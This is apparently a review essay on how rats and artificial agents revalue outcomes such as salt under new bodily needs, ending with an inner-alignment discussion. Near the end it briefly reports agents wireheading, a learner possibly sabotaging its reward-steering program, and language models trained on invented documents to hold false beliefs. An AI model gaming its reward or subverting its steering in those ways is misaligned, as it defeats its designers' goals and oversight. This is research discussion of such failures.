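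The weak point is the +2, the salt's new value. Dayan and Berridge point out that the rat's memory of strong salt would supply only −2, so predicting saltiness is necessary but not sufficient to produce the new value. An innate evaluation rule could supply it, but the equation does not explain where such a rule comes from. They say that nobody has yet worked out a full procedure for the calculation.

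Zhang and colleagues had already raised a different objection to explaining "wanting" as planning. A rat that has worked out that a reward is now valuable should go on wanting it after the cue disappears. But in transfer tests, rats press more while the cue is present and stop soon after it ends, even though their need or a drug's effect persists. Firing in the ventral pallidum usually fades within a second of the cue's onset. These results count against a stable plan but are compatible with a brief prediction that depends on the cue.

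Stimulus substitution could produce this kind of prediction if the lever partly reactivates the neurons that respond to salt. Dayan and Berridge treat this as the simplest step beyond predicting value alone, because the rat does not have to imagine a series of events or hold a plan in memory.

Dayan and Berridge leave open whether substitution works only when the outcome directly follows the cue or also works over longer sequences. If it works only over short gaps, that helps to explain why responses to the salt lever changed at once and lever pressing for sugar water did not. The full equation does not help to explain this difference. It covers as many future steps as necessary, so pressing a lever should change as quickly as opening a flap.

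### Outcomes that become vague with training

The model-based account has to explain why animals sometimes keep working for an outcome that has lost its value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the animal's prediction of the outcome may become less specific with long training, which they call defocusing. A rat that began by expecting a particular sugar solution might come to expect only "something tasty". If the solution later lost its value, the rat would still expect something tasty and so would keep working.

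They compare it to smelling food while walking down a street around mealtime. People may feel hungry for the food without being able to tell what it is. Their expectation is vague, but it is more than a stored feeling that something good will happen. If they read in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic, the same smell might attract them less there, whereas a pure cached value could not change in response to the report.

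In a 2004 study, Peter Holland trained rats for a long time. After their food lost its value, a cue for that food still made them press the lever that had produced it more, but they put their heads into the food dish less often during the cue. A single cached value for the cue cannot easily explain both results. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rats had a vague prediction that encouraged pressing and a precise one that guided them to the dish.

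This flexibility makes the idea hard to test, because it can attribute an animal's adjustment to a precise prediction and a failure to adjust to a vague one. Dayan and Berridge propose using transfer tests to measure vagueness independently. A cue that evokes "tasty food" should make a rat work harder for other foods but not for a very different reward, such as a drug. A cue that carries only a general positive value should make the rat work harder for both.

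Blurring could explain part of Dickinson and Dawson's thirst result. Rats that think of both sugar water and pellets as "tasty food" would have no reason to prefer one when they become thirsty. But the rats had only moderate training, and blurring is supposed to develop over long training. The Dead Sea rats had at least 50 pairings with salt, yet their prediction was still precise enough to change their response to one lever and not the others. It is also unclear why drinking sugar water while thirsty before training should keep a prediction precise when drinking it while hungry does not.

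### When a stored value seems more reliable

Daw and colleagues instead explain the failures by proposing that the brain estimates an action's value both by looking ahead to its consequences and by recalling a cached value. In their account, the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour, even if the other is higher.

The two estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the outcome can change the value of every action that leads to it. But each step of the search adds some error. Recalling a cached value involves no search, but the value takes more experience to become accurate, since new information has to spread backwards through a chain of estimates that may themselves be wrong.

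Daw and colleagues simulated a task in which an animal presses a lever and then enters a food tray. With long training, cached values came to control the lever press, but looking ahead still controlled entry to the tray, which is one step closer to the food. When they added a second action and a second reward, the simulated animal had less experience of each, and looking ahead also kept control of the actions further from the food. These results match the main findings from experiments in which food loses its value.

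On this view, a rat may already know enough to work out what sugar water is worth to it when thirsty, but not rely on the result. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| | Estimate from looking ahead | Its uncertainty | Cached estimate | Its uncertainty | Value that controls pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drinking sugar water while thirsty | 5 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| After drinking sugar water while thirsty | 5 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 5 |

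Drinking the sugar water has made the first estimate more certain without changing either one. In Dickinson and Balleine's theory, by contrast, the rat finds out what the sugar water is worth by drinking it.

The proposal can accommodate several awkward results. Very dilute sugar water is similar to plain water, so a rat could be fairly certain of its value in thirst without having tasted it while thirsty. Actions close to the outcome involve fewer steps and less error. Experience before training can help because it makes the outcome's value more certain, whichever action later produces it.

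The salt result is harder to explain in terms of uncertainty. The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment had never lacked sodium, while Dickinson and Dawson's rats had been thirsty before. If an unfamiliar need creates uncertainty, the salt prediction should have been the less certain of the two. Dayan and Berridge reply that predictions from cues may be more certain than predictions about actions, because the rat does not have to estimate whether its own action will produce the outcome. This is possible, but none of these experiments measured the rats' uncertainty.

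The training conditions are also a problem. Lopez and colleagues' rats had only four half-hour sessions with the lever, and Dickinson and Dawson's rats worked with two actions for two outcomes. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, looking ahead has the advantage in both situations. The new need would have to add enough uncertainty to outweigh this advantage, and the simulations do not show whether it would.

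### Storing payoffs and costs separately

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, avoid a choice between multiplying and adding by treating every outcome as having a payoff and a cost. They start from the idea that a bodily state becomes less desirable with the square of its distance from the ideal. If m is how far the body is below its ideal level and r is the amount that an outcome supplies, the value U of the outcome is the resulting improvement:

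U = ½m² − ½(m − r)² = mr − r²/2

The benefit, mr, grows with the need, while the penalty, r²/2, stays the same. A squirt that supplies two units of sodium is worth 0 − 2 = −2 to a rat with normal sodium and 4 − 2 = +2 to a rat two units short. The formula reproduces the salt values in the worked example in both conditions.

The researchers suggest that the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, could carry out this calculation. So-called Go neurons promote actions, and Nogo neurons hold them back. Dopamine strengthens the effect of Go neurons and weakens that of Nogo neurons. If the Go connections store r and the Nogo connections store r²/2, dopamine can represent the current need and shift the balance between them. With D for the dopamine level, G for the strength of the Go connections and N for that of the Nogo connections, the output is

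T = DG − (1 − D)N, where D = m / (1 + m)

For the salt squirt, G and N are both 2. With normal sodium, D is 0 and the output is −2, so the rat doesn't act. With a shortage of two units, D is ⅔ and the output is 4/3 − 2/3 = ⅔, so it acts. The output is smaller than U but always has the same sign.

But the rat has to learn G and N first. In the more exact of the two learning rules that van Swieten and Bogacz test, the change in G after each experience is proportional to m. A rat with normal sodium has an m of 0, so it learns only the cost, N, and nothing about the payoff, G. If G starts at 0.1, as in their simulations, and N reaches 2, then when sodium runs low and m is 2, the salt lever is worth 2 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.8, and the simulated rat would go on avoiding it.

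Van Swieten and Bogacz find that their model learns the right payoffs and costs only when training covers different levels of need, which the Dead Sea training did not. They successfully simulate an earlier experiment in which sodium-depleted rats drank more of a flavour that had been paired with salt. But they gave the simulated rats a slight need for salt during training and made each serving small. By their formula, each serving was worth 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.125 = −0.025, which is barely unpleasant. They also gave salt and fructose separate need signals, so they assumed that the change is specific to salt rather than explaining it.

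The model is better at explaining dopamine responses. It reproduces the absence of a dopamine response in Cone and colleagues' experiment because the simulated rats learn little about a salt cue when they do not need salt. Van Swieten and Bogacz calculate that Zhang and colleagues' additive formula would instead give the cue a value of −1 when sodium is normal and about +0.1 in a shortage, if kappa rose to 3.

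The feature that explains the missing dopamine response therefore also prevents the model from explaining why the Dead Sea rats approached the lever. If both results are right, the value that attracted the rats probably did not come from any dopamine-driven learning about the cue.

The same learning rule explains why an animal may prefer a place where it used to be in need. In the simulations, training during hunger strengthens the Go connections. In a Y-shaped maze, fish preferred the arm where they had found food while hungry to the arm where they had found it while nearly full, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Stouffer's rats kept preferring the compartment where they had found salt while short of sodium, even after they had recovered.

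In Millidge and colleagues' account, the animal stores a separate value for each type of reward and combines these values according to current need, which avoids part of the learning problem. In the worked example, the salt lever could predict one squirt of salt and no sucrose. Changing the weight given to salt from −2 to +2 would then reverse that lever's value without affecting the sucrose lever. As with Dayan and Berridge's equation, something still has to set the weight for a need that the rat has never felt.

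### Predicting what will happen to the body

Byrnes suggests where that weight might come from in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. On this account, the rat learns to predict salt, but innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine whether salt is good. These circuits contain something like the rule "if sodium is low and salt is about to arrive, be motivated." They get almost all their information about the future from the learning parts of the brain.

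Two kinds of learned prediction reach these circuits. One estimates how motivating a thought will be, based on similar past thoughts. Byrnes calls this valence. The other kind predicts particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling nauseous. Byrnes estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents, while each of the hundreds of bodily predictors takes up a tiny fraction of 1%.

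In the Dead Sea experiment, the salt lever triggers the prediction that salt is about to arrive, both before and after the need changes. The innate circuits respond to that prediction with disgust when sodium is normal and with motivation when it is short, so the lever's value goes from −2 to +2. The sucrose lever triggers a different prediction, so its value does not change. This explains why the reversal is fast and specific to the salt lever, without requiring the rat to have learned what salt is worth in a shortage.

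In the thirst experiment, the innate circuits contain the information that drinking is good during thirst, and the learning parts of the brain contain the information that pressing leads to sugar water. Byrnes argues that the brain never combines the two, because bodily predictions fade over the steps between pressing and drinking. Valence fades much more slowly.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with someone whose crush will go out with them only if they get a job. Two months later, the person is spell-checking a cover letter. The hope of a date still gives them a reason to do it, but their heart does not race when they press the spell-check button, as it would if their crush were about to walk into the room.

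Retasting works because the rat's feelings are among the inputs to the valence predictor. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns that the combination of thirst and sugar water is good. Later, it learns that a lever produces sugar water. When it is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar water, the combination is familiar, and the thought motivates it. This explains why the tasting can happen before the rat has seen the lever.

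Byrnes treats the eight-second wait for the salt as effectively no delay. The rat learns to expect salt from what it perceives just before the squirt, and this is almost the same as what it perceives when the lever first appears.

Byrnes explains the behavior of Dickinson and Nicholas's rats much as Dickinson and Balleine do. In this account, the box triggered a weak prediction of salt, and when the rat was short of salt, its innate circuits promoted whatever it was thinking of doing, which was often pressing the lever.

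The January 2026 correction about Dickinson's watermelon weakens the idea that all bodily predictions fade quickly. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several nausea predictors, perhaps in the amygdala and the insula. In his account, tasting the fruit let one set train another that responds to weaker triggers, which would explain how nausea could spread to the distant idea of eating the fruit. Alternatively, the illness may first have become linked to signals that only real food produces, such as some smell signals. Tasting the fruit would then have linked nausea to signals that imagination can also produce.

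Byrnes still holds that valence generally extends further than bodily predictions. But if some bodily predictions can also extend to distant plans, the account needs a way to tell in advance which ones will. Otherwise, one could explain an immediate change by assuming that a prediction had lasted, and a failure to change by assuming that it had faded.

Byrnes's account, like Dayan and Berridge's, combines a learned prediction of the outcome with an evaluation that need can change, though the two accounts use different terms. Byrnes objects to the term "model-based" because it groups an innate circuit with a learned understanding of the world, and the two develop in different ways. This distinction matters for the Dead Sea experiment because the animals could have learned to predict salt, but if the need was truly new, they could not have learned salt's value in a shortage.

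### Comparing the accounts

The finding that some rats adjusted to a change from thirst to hunger without retasting is the least reliable of the results to be explained. Niv and colleagues list this change among those for which other experiments found that retasting mattered. Dayan and Berridge describe a 1952 maze experiment in which rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water when they became hungry, ignoring the food. They switched to the food after eating some in the maze while hungry. Failing to predict that some rats adjust without retasting should therefore count only slightly against an account.

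| Account | Salt cue changes immediately | Other cues stay the same | Retasting before training helps | Actions near the outcome change first | Thirst-to-hunger exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa | yes, by adding | only if each appetite has its own kappa | no | yes | no |
| Model-based equation | yes, with a rule for the new need | yes | no | no | yes |
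| Model-based equation with blurring | only if the prediction of salt stays precise | yes | not clearly | not clearly | possibly |
| Uncertainty-based control | yes, if the cue's prediction is certain enough | yes | yes | yes | if the thirsty rats were also hungry |
| Payoff and cost | not after training with normal sodium only | only with separate need signals | no | no | if the thirsty rats were also hungry |
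| Bodily predictions that fade | yes | yes | yes | yes | if the thirsty rats were also hungry |

Byrnes's account and Daw and colleagues' uncertainty-based control explain the most results. Byrnes's has a slight advantage because it directly explains the value of salt in a new shortage, while Daw and colleagues' proposal has to assume that the rat can already work out that value. However, both accounts are flexible, and neither has an independent measure of the quantity it depends on, which is fading for Byrnes and uncertainty for Daw and colleagues.

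Daw and colleagues and Byrnes disagree about what a thirsty rat lacks if it has never drunk sugar water while thirsty. According to Daw and colleagues, the rat can already calculate the new value, but a more certain cached value overrides it. They therefore predict that rats without a working system for cached values would not need to drink sugar water while thirsty first. Byrnes's account implies that they still would, because removing the cached value would not link the lever to a prediction of drinking.

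Experimenters could test this by damaging the dorsolateral striatum, the part of the striatum that Daw and colleagues associate with cached values, in some rats and not others. Earlier studies found that rats with this damage learn to press a lever fairly normally, and that their pressing remains sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Half of each group would first drink strong sugar water while thirsty, and the other half while hungry. All the rats would then learn, while hungry, to press a lever for the sugar water and pull a chain for pellets. Finally, they would take an extinction test while thirsty.

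| Dorsolateral striatum | Drank sugar water before training while | Uncertainty-based control predicts | Byrnes's account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | hungry | no preference | no preference |
| Intact | thirsty | prefers the lever | prefers the lever |
| Damaged | hungry | prefers the lever | no preference |
| Damaged | thirsty | prefers the lever | prefers the lever |

The two accounts predict different results in the third row. The fourth row is an essential check because Byrnes also places the valence predictor in the striatum, so the damage might impair it. If rats with the damage failed to prefer the lever even after drinking sugar water while thirsty, the third-row result would be uninformative. If they preferred it only after that experience, the result would count against Daw and colleagues' account but would fit both Byrnes's theory and Dickinson and Balleine's.

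## Artificial agents whose needs change

Nobody knows exactly how a rat's brain turns saltiness and a lack of sodium into a value. In a simulated agent, the researcher writes the rule for doing this, which makes it easier to find out what else the agent must have to respond correctly to a new need.

In many simulations, the program uses a rule to calculate rewards from the agent's needs, but the agent receives only the rewards, not the rule. It then has to learn from them how value depends on need, and what it learns may hold only for the needs it experienced in training.

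### Needs as an input to a network

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, trained neural networks whose reward depended on several needs at once:

reward = μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + …

Here r is the amount of each resource and μ is the current need for it. For salt, μ might be −1 in a rat with normal sodium and +1 in a rat short of sodium. The network took the agent's position and needs as inputs and was trained by temporal-difference learning to estimate the future reward of each action.

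In the main task, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms, which offered water, food, sleep and play. Each need grew by one per step up to a ceiling. Entering a room earned a reward equal to the need for its resource and reset that need to zero. Moving back and forth between two rooms earned an average of 1 per step. If the ceiling was high enough, a 12-step tour of all four rooms earned more, because needs grew while the agent was elsewhere. The tour's three steps in each room earned 9, 0 and 1, an average of 3.33.

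The researchers trained 41 networks with ceilings from 1 to 100. They found the two-room plan when the ceiling was low and the tour when it was high. Another 41 networks earned rewards the same way but received zeros in place of their needs. Only one of them learned the tour, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. These networks had no memory, so they could not infer the size of each need from past visits.

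In one test, Shuvaev and colleagues went beyond the training range. They trained a single network with ceilings from 1 to 10, giving it the ceiling as an extra input, and then raised the ceiling to 15. Without further training, the network switched to a new version of the tour that included a two-step pause in one room. This earned 47 every 14 steps, or 3.36 per step, slightly more than the ordinary tour.

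The network extrapolated only slightly, since no need rises above 11 on the new route and the maximum in training was 10. It also did not find a better plan, which was to pause for two steps in all four rooms and would have earned 68 every 20 steps, or 3.40 per step. Every resource was good throughout, so the test did not require the network to treat something bad as good.

A second task tested combinations of needs. The agent had to visit three target cities out of ten by the shortest route, with a need of 1 for each target and 0 for the others. It took the shortest route in 82% of tests, and its routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest. But there are only 120 ways to choose three cities from ten, and the network trained on 100,000 randomly chosen sets, so its training almost certainly included every combination in the tests.

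In a third task, a network learned to predict drops of water when its need input was +1 and puffs of air when it was −1. Training included both values, so the task did not test an unfamiliar need either.

Shuvaev and colleagues therefore did not run the equivalent of the Dead Sea experiment, in which a network would learn about salt only at a need of −1 and then be tested with it at +1. There is little reason to expect such a network to succeed. If the need input never changed during training, the network could predict every reward correctly by ignoring that input and treating salt as bad. Training would not favour the correct rule over this simpler one.

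### Separating outcomes from their worth

An agent can avoid this problem if it learns about outcomes separately from their worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to do this. The agent learns how much of each outcome to expect after an action, and these expected amounts are called successor features. To find the action's value, the agent multiplies each amount by a weight and adds the results:

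Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, ψ lists the expected outcomes, with later ones discounted, and w lists their weights. If the outcomes are salt and sugar, in that order, an action that produces one unit of salt and no sugar has ψ = (1, 0). The weights w are (−1, +1) when sodium is normal and (+1, +1) when it is short.

| Action | Expected outcomes | Value with normal sodium | Value in a shortage |
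|---|---|---|---|
| Salt action | (1, 0) | 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = +1 |
| Sugar action | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The salt action's value reverses without any new learning, and the other two values stay the same. Millidge and colleagues use separate values for each type of reward, which work in much the same way.

The values of actions further from the outcome change just as readily. If the discount factor is 0.9, an action one step before the salt action has expected outcomes of (0.9, 0), so its value goes from −0.9 to +0.9. In rats, by contrast, earlier actions usually changed only after retasting.

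The expected outcomes also depend on what the agent does next. An agent that always turns away from salt learns the outcomes of doing so, but may learn little about how to obtain salt. Successor-feature agents therefore often learn several policies, or ways of behaving, and store the expected outcomes of each. When the weights change, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value.

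In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) tested an agent in a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw the room from a first-person view and collected objects by running into them. It received only positive rewards during training, but in some of the nine test tasks, certain objects brought negative rewards. The agent did well on the test tasks almost immediately, and on some of those with negative rewards it did considerably better than agents that learned the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

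This is a reversal from good to bad. The Dead Sea rats had to switch from bad to good, and Barreto and colleagues explain why that could be harder for their agent. If every object had brought a negative reward in training, standing still would have been the best policy in every task, so the agent would have had no stored policy for collecting anything, even with the right weights.

The rats' situation was easier in two ways. Salt arrived whatever they did, so they could learn what the salt lever signalled even while avoiding it. They had also practised approaching and nibbling the sugar lever. Training a successor-feature agent on an equivalent of the salt lever alone would show how much that practice matters. The agent should still predict salt, but it might not know how to approach the lever.

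### Where the new weights come from

In the worked example, the reversal came entirely from changing the weight of salt from −1 to +1. The expected outcomes, (1, 0), don't indicate whether salt is good, so a person or some other mechanism has to supply the new weight.

*Task Relabelling for Multi-task Transfer using Successor Features* (2022) describes two possibilities. If the agent receives the right weights, it needs no further training. Otherwise it can learn them from a few rewards, which is much faster than learning a new policy. Barreto and colleagues' agent in the simulated room used the second method, so it had some experience of the test rewards. It adjusted its weights after each one:

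w ← w + α(r − φ · w)φ

Here φ is the list of outcomes just received, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose the salt weight is −1, α is 0.5 and the agent has just become short of sodium. The first squirt of salt brings a reward of +1 when the agent expected −1. The error is 2, so the salt weight rises to 0. A second squirt raises it to 0.5.

This resembles incentive learning. One taste of salt changes the value of every action that leads to salt, even if the agent tastes it somewhere else. To match Lopez and colleagues' rats fully, the agent would need separate weights for each need state, because what those rats learned about a drink while sated did not carry over to thirst.

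Successor features can therefore reproduce both the thirst result and the salt result. An agent that learns its weights from rewards has to taste the outcome again, while an agent whose weights change automatically with its need can respond at once.

The list of outcomes also limits which rewards the weights can represent. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that successor features work only if every new reward is a weighted sum of the features on the list. An agent that recorded only "strong taste" could not raise the value of salt without also changing the value of sugar. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), if the reward is such a sum, a standard statistical fit recovers it exactly and the resulting policy is optimal.

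Barreto and colleagues calculated how much an imperfect list could cost:

loss of value ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (a + b + ε)

The first error, a, is the largest difference between the true reward and the closest reward that the features can represent. The second, b, is the difference between that closest reward and the reward of the nearest training task, and ε is the error in the agent's value estimates. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the multiplier is 20, so a mismatch of 0.1 in the reward could lower the value by up to 2.

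The agent in the simulated room did better than this worst case. The researchers retrained it on tasks that always gave two of the four object types the same reward, then tested it on tasks where those rewards differed. Its performance fell in some tasks, but generally not by much. A rat that confused two outcomes might also do reasonably well, unless a new need made one of them good and the other bad.

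### What a set point predicts for an unfamiliar shortage

A rule from homeostatic reinforcement learning could supply the new value. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as a reduction in drive, as Yoshida and colleagues do. In the versions that Keramati and Gutkin prefer, drive grows faster than the distance from the set point. The table uses one such version, in which drive is the square of that distance. Each squirt in the table adds two units of sodium.

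| Sodium shortage before the squirt | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 | +20 |

The rule gives a reward for a shortage of six units even if the agent has never been more than two units short. It predicts that salt will be more rewarding in this new state than ever before.

Whether the agent can anticipate that reward depends on how it learns. Keramati and Gutkin's basic agent stores a separate value for each action in each internal state, so it must experience a state to learn what its actions are worth there. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and never went beyond 40 in a million trials. At 50 units, its actions would still have had their starting values of zero. The basic agent should therefore be indifferent to salt at first when it runs short of it for the first time.

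Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that predicts the outcome of each action and calculates how much that outcome would reduce its current drive. This agent would seek salt as soon as it became short of sodium. But it would also work for sugar water as soon as it became thirsty, so it has the same difficulty explaining the thirst results as Dayan and Berridge's model-based equation.

The simulated agent uses an outcome's taste to estimate what it will do for the body. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water delivered to the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. The agent did the same, because water it could not taste had an expected benefit of zero. A correct evaluation rule can therefore produce the wrong value if the agent misjudges an outcome's effect on the body.

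The rule may also be wrong outside the training range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) contrasts a drive that counts any distance from the set point with one that counts only shortages. Suppose drive equals the distance in the first case and the size of the shortage in the second. The two-unit squirt is then worth +2 under both rules whenever the agent is at least two units short of sodium. At the set point, it is worth −2 under the first rule and 0 under the second. An agent trained only during shortages of at least two units could not learn from that training which rule applies when it has enough sodium.

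### Recent tests with new goals and rewards

Most of the recent experiments change an agent's goal or reward instead of simulating a bodily need. The agent receives information about the goal, which plays the same role as a need signal because it determines which outcomes are now worth pursuing.

An agent can know its goal and still fail because it cannot represent the outcome. In *Dueling World Models* (2026), an agent learned to predict the results of its moves from 200,000 recorded steps in a four-room maze. Each recording ended when the agent reached the goal, so the data never included a move that started there. The trained model located every other position almost perfectly but placed the goal 10.5 squares from its true position. The agent used this model to plan its moves and never succeeded. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, its success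 rate rose to 100%. The standard measures of prediction were excellent in both cases, so they could not be used to detect the failure.

The form of the goal signal can matter just as much. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares two ways of telling an agent which object to grasp.

| Goal signal | Success with trained objects | Success with new objects |
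|---|---|---|
| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Mask marking the object in view | 89% | about 90% |

An agent given a picture of the goal had to learn to match the picture to an object in front of it, and what it learned did not extend well to new objects. In the grasping study, the mask already provided this match, so a new object gave the agent much the same kind of input as a familiar one. A need signal might work similarly. A rat's brain may represent the animal's first severe sodium shortage in a form that its circuits for evaluating salt can use immediately.

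An agent with the correct reward weights can still predict values poorly if its surroundings also change. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) gave agents the true reward weights and information about how their actions worked in each test setting. A standard successor-feature agent could not use the information about actions, and its predicted values were wrong by 0.131 on average. An agent trained in the same four environments but designed to use both the weights and the action information had a substantially smaller error.

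*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar limit in a coloured grid world. Agents based on successor features adapted to new rewards within six attempts if the environment stayed the same, but failed when it varied. Agents trained specifically to adapt handled more varied environments, but only after training with many different rewards. The Dead Sea rats had an easier problem because their box and levers worked as before.

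Artificial agents also have difficulty with new combinations of familiar goals or task elements. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) explains that an agent trained on one goal at a time may need behaviour it has never practised when several goals matter together, and that an earlier successor-feature method had limited success without extra learning. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), an agent internally rehearsed a task that combined familiar elements in a way the researchers had withheld from training, then made one real attempt. Its score levelled off well below the maximum of 8.

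A reward rule may reward the wrong thing even when it is known exactly, works as written and takes accurate needs as input. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents needs to explore, pick things up and open things, while their task was to get through locked doors to a goal or a ball. Drive was the sum of the squared needs, and each need started at 0.5. If we ignore the growth of needs during a step, fully relieving one need earns 0.25, while a press that sets all three to zero earns 0.75. The paper describes the result as wireheading, which means obtaining reward by manipulating its source instead of doing the task.

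### What an immediate reversal requires

An agent can reverse its response to salt before tasting it again if it predicts salt specifically, receives a signal of its current need, and applies a rule that is correct for that need. It must also be able to act on the new value, which an agent that has only learned to stand still may be unable to do.

The rule is the hardest of these to learn from experience. Shuvaev and colleagues' network extended what it had learned to slightly larger needs, but its training had already included many examples of reward rising with need. None of these experiments shows a network inferring on its own that an outcome which has always been bad will become good under a need it has never had. In the salt example, the new weight came from outside, and in Keramati and Gutkin's agent, the reversal came from a drive formula that the researchers had written. The rule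 a rat uses in its first sodium shortage most likely came from evolution.

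## What the animal results imply for trained AI systems

Evolution gave rats a rule for valuing salt when they lack sodium, even if a particular rat has never lacked it before. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes argued that programmers might be able to do something similar for AI. The post was about inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that an agent pursues the goal its programmer intended. Byrnes described the genome as "trying" to give the rat the goal of eating salt when it lacks sodium, and he found it remarkable that the goal was in place before the rat had ever been short of sodium.

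### A fixed rule and a learned lever

The genome contains no information about levers, so a rat's brain has to learn what a lever is and what follows it. Byrnes's main question was how an innate circuit can identify which of the many learned patterns means that salt is coming, since it has no obvious way to do so.

His preferred answer was that a separate module in the brain learns to predict the taste of salt. Taste receptors respond whenever real salt is in the mouth, and the module uses those responses as the correct answers to learn which patterns of brain activity tend to come just before them. After that, the patterns alone produce a signal that the rat expects salt, and an innate rule can reward the rat for expecting it if its sodium is low.

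Byrnes suggested that programmers could copy this arrangement by labelling certain events, training a module to recognise when an AI system's internal activity predicts one of them, and having a fixed program reward or penalise the system accordingly. He said he did not know whether this was a good idea. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called it basically a form of relaxed adversarial training, which penalises a system for what its internal workings suggest it would do, as well as for what it has done.

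### Objections from readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, objected in the comments on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that evolution had not given rats the goal it selects for. Natural selection favours only passing on genes, and rats have no concept of that. They evolved complicated machinery that produces many separate drives. Yudkowsky thought salt appetite looks like a simple goal to people only because they have similar machinery.

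Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky was comparing evolution to a training process that shapes an entire AI system, while he himself was comparing the genome to code that a programmer writes. He agreed with Yudkowsky about systems built the first way. In his picture, programmers write a general learning algorithm and a smaller program that steers it with rewards, much as genes wire up the brainstem and hypothalamus. He conceded that the simplest steering program, which rewards what the programmer wants, would be unreliable because the learner might extrapolate wrongly to new situations or sabotage the program.

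Current language models fit Yudkowsky's comparison better, because training shapes almost the whole network and nobody writes a separate steering program inside it.

Adam Gleave, another alignment researcher, questioned Byrnes's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning could not do what the rats did. He imagined a simple agent that has learned that a lever produces salt water. When the agent runs short of salt, it plans ahead, works out that salt water now brings a positive reward, and presses the lever. Byrnes asked how the agent could know this, since an agent that had only seen past rewards would probably assume that the shortage made no difference, or at best become uncertain and explore. The rats behaved as if they knew specifically that salt was now good.

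Byrnes and Gleave largely agreed in the end. Their discussion centered on a difference between two game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaZero can work out the true reward in any position it imagines, while MuZero has to learn to predict rewards from the ones it has received. Gleave's agent succeeds if it resembles AlphaZero, as does Keramati and Gutkin's planning agent. Byrnes added this exception to the post but doubted that brains work this way, because a rat's reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions, and the rat probably can't run all of that on imagined cases.

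Two other commenters noticed that if the brain rewards a salt-deprived rat for thinking about salt, the rat could just sit and imagine it. Byrnes changed the proposal so that the reward depended on how the rat's expectation of salt was changing:

reward = expectation of salt now − expectation a moment ago

Suppose the expectation rises from 0 to 0.4 when the rat first thinks of salt, and to 0.9 as it forms a plan to get some. The rat gets a reward of 0.4 and then 0.5. If it drops the plan, it loses 0.9, so daydreaming brings no net reward. Byrnes later decided that this was probably the wrong explanation for the Dead Sea experiment, where the salt arrives whatever the rat does.

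### Why Byrnes withdrew the post

In 2022 Byrnes still considered the post correct in spirit but listed several mistakes in it. He also said he had not known about incentive learning when he wrote it. In incentive learning experiments, rats at first fail to do things that the post implies they should do without practice. In 2024 he marked the post as deprecated and directed readers to its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

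The replacement keeps the innate rule for salt but adds that such a rule can act only on predictions that reach it. In Byrnes's account of the thirst experiment, the predictions do not reach such a rule.

This is less encouraging for designers than the 2020 argument. A system could have a correct evaluator and accurate predictions and still act wrongly, and testing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

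Language models can also fail to use information they have. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to make them accept false claims. In early experiments, the models reliably gave the false claim when asked about it directly but often did not act on it in other tasks. The researchers changed the training to make the models recall the claims more readily, but in some tasks the models still rarely did. The cause may be quite different from the one in thirsty rats, but in both cases a test of what the learner knows would give a misleading idea of what it will do.

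### A new need for the rat but an old one for its ancestors

Yudkowsky's comment also pointed out that the states a rat values without experience have something in common with states its ancestors did experience. Many of those ancestors must have run short of sodium, and those that sought salt were more likely to survive. If evolution counts as a kind of training, it included sodium shortages.

The rats in the Dead Sea experiment had learned what the lever signalled, but the value of salt in a shortage most likely came from a rule that natural selection had tested over many generations. The experiment therefore does not show that learned values can extend correctly to a situation without precedent.

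However, as one commenter observed, levers that produce salt water did not exist in the environment where rats evolved. The experiment is good evidence that an old rule can apply immediately to a newly learned cue. This is useful for AI systems because no programmer can list every cue a system will learn about. But the programmer still has to anticipate the need or write a rule general enough to cover it.

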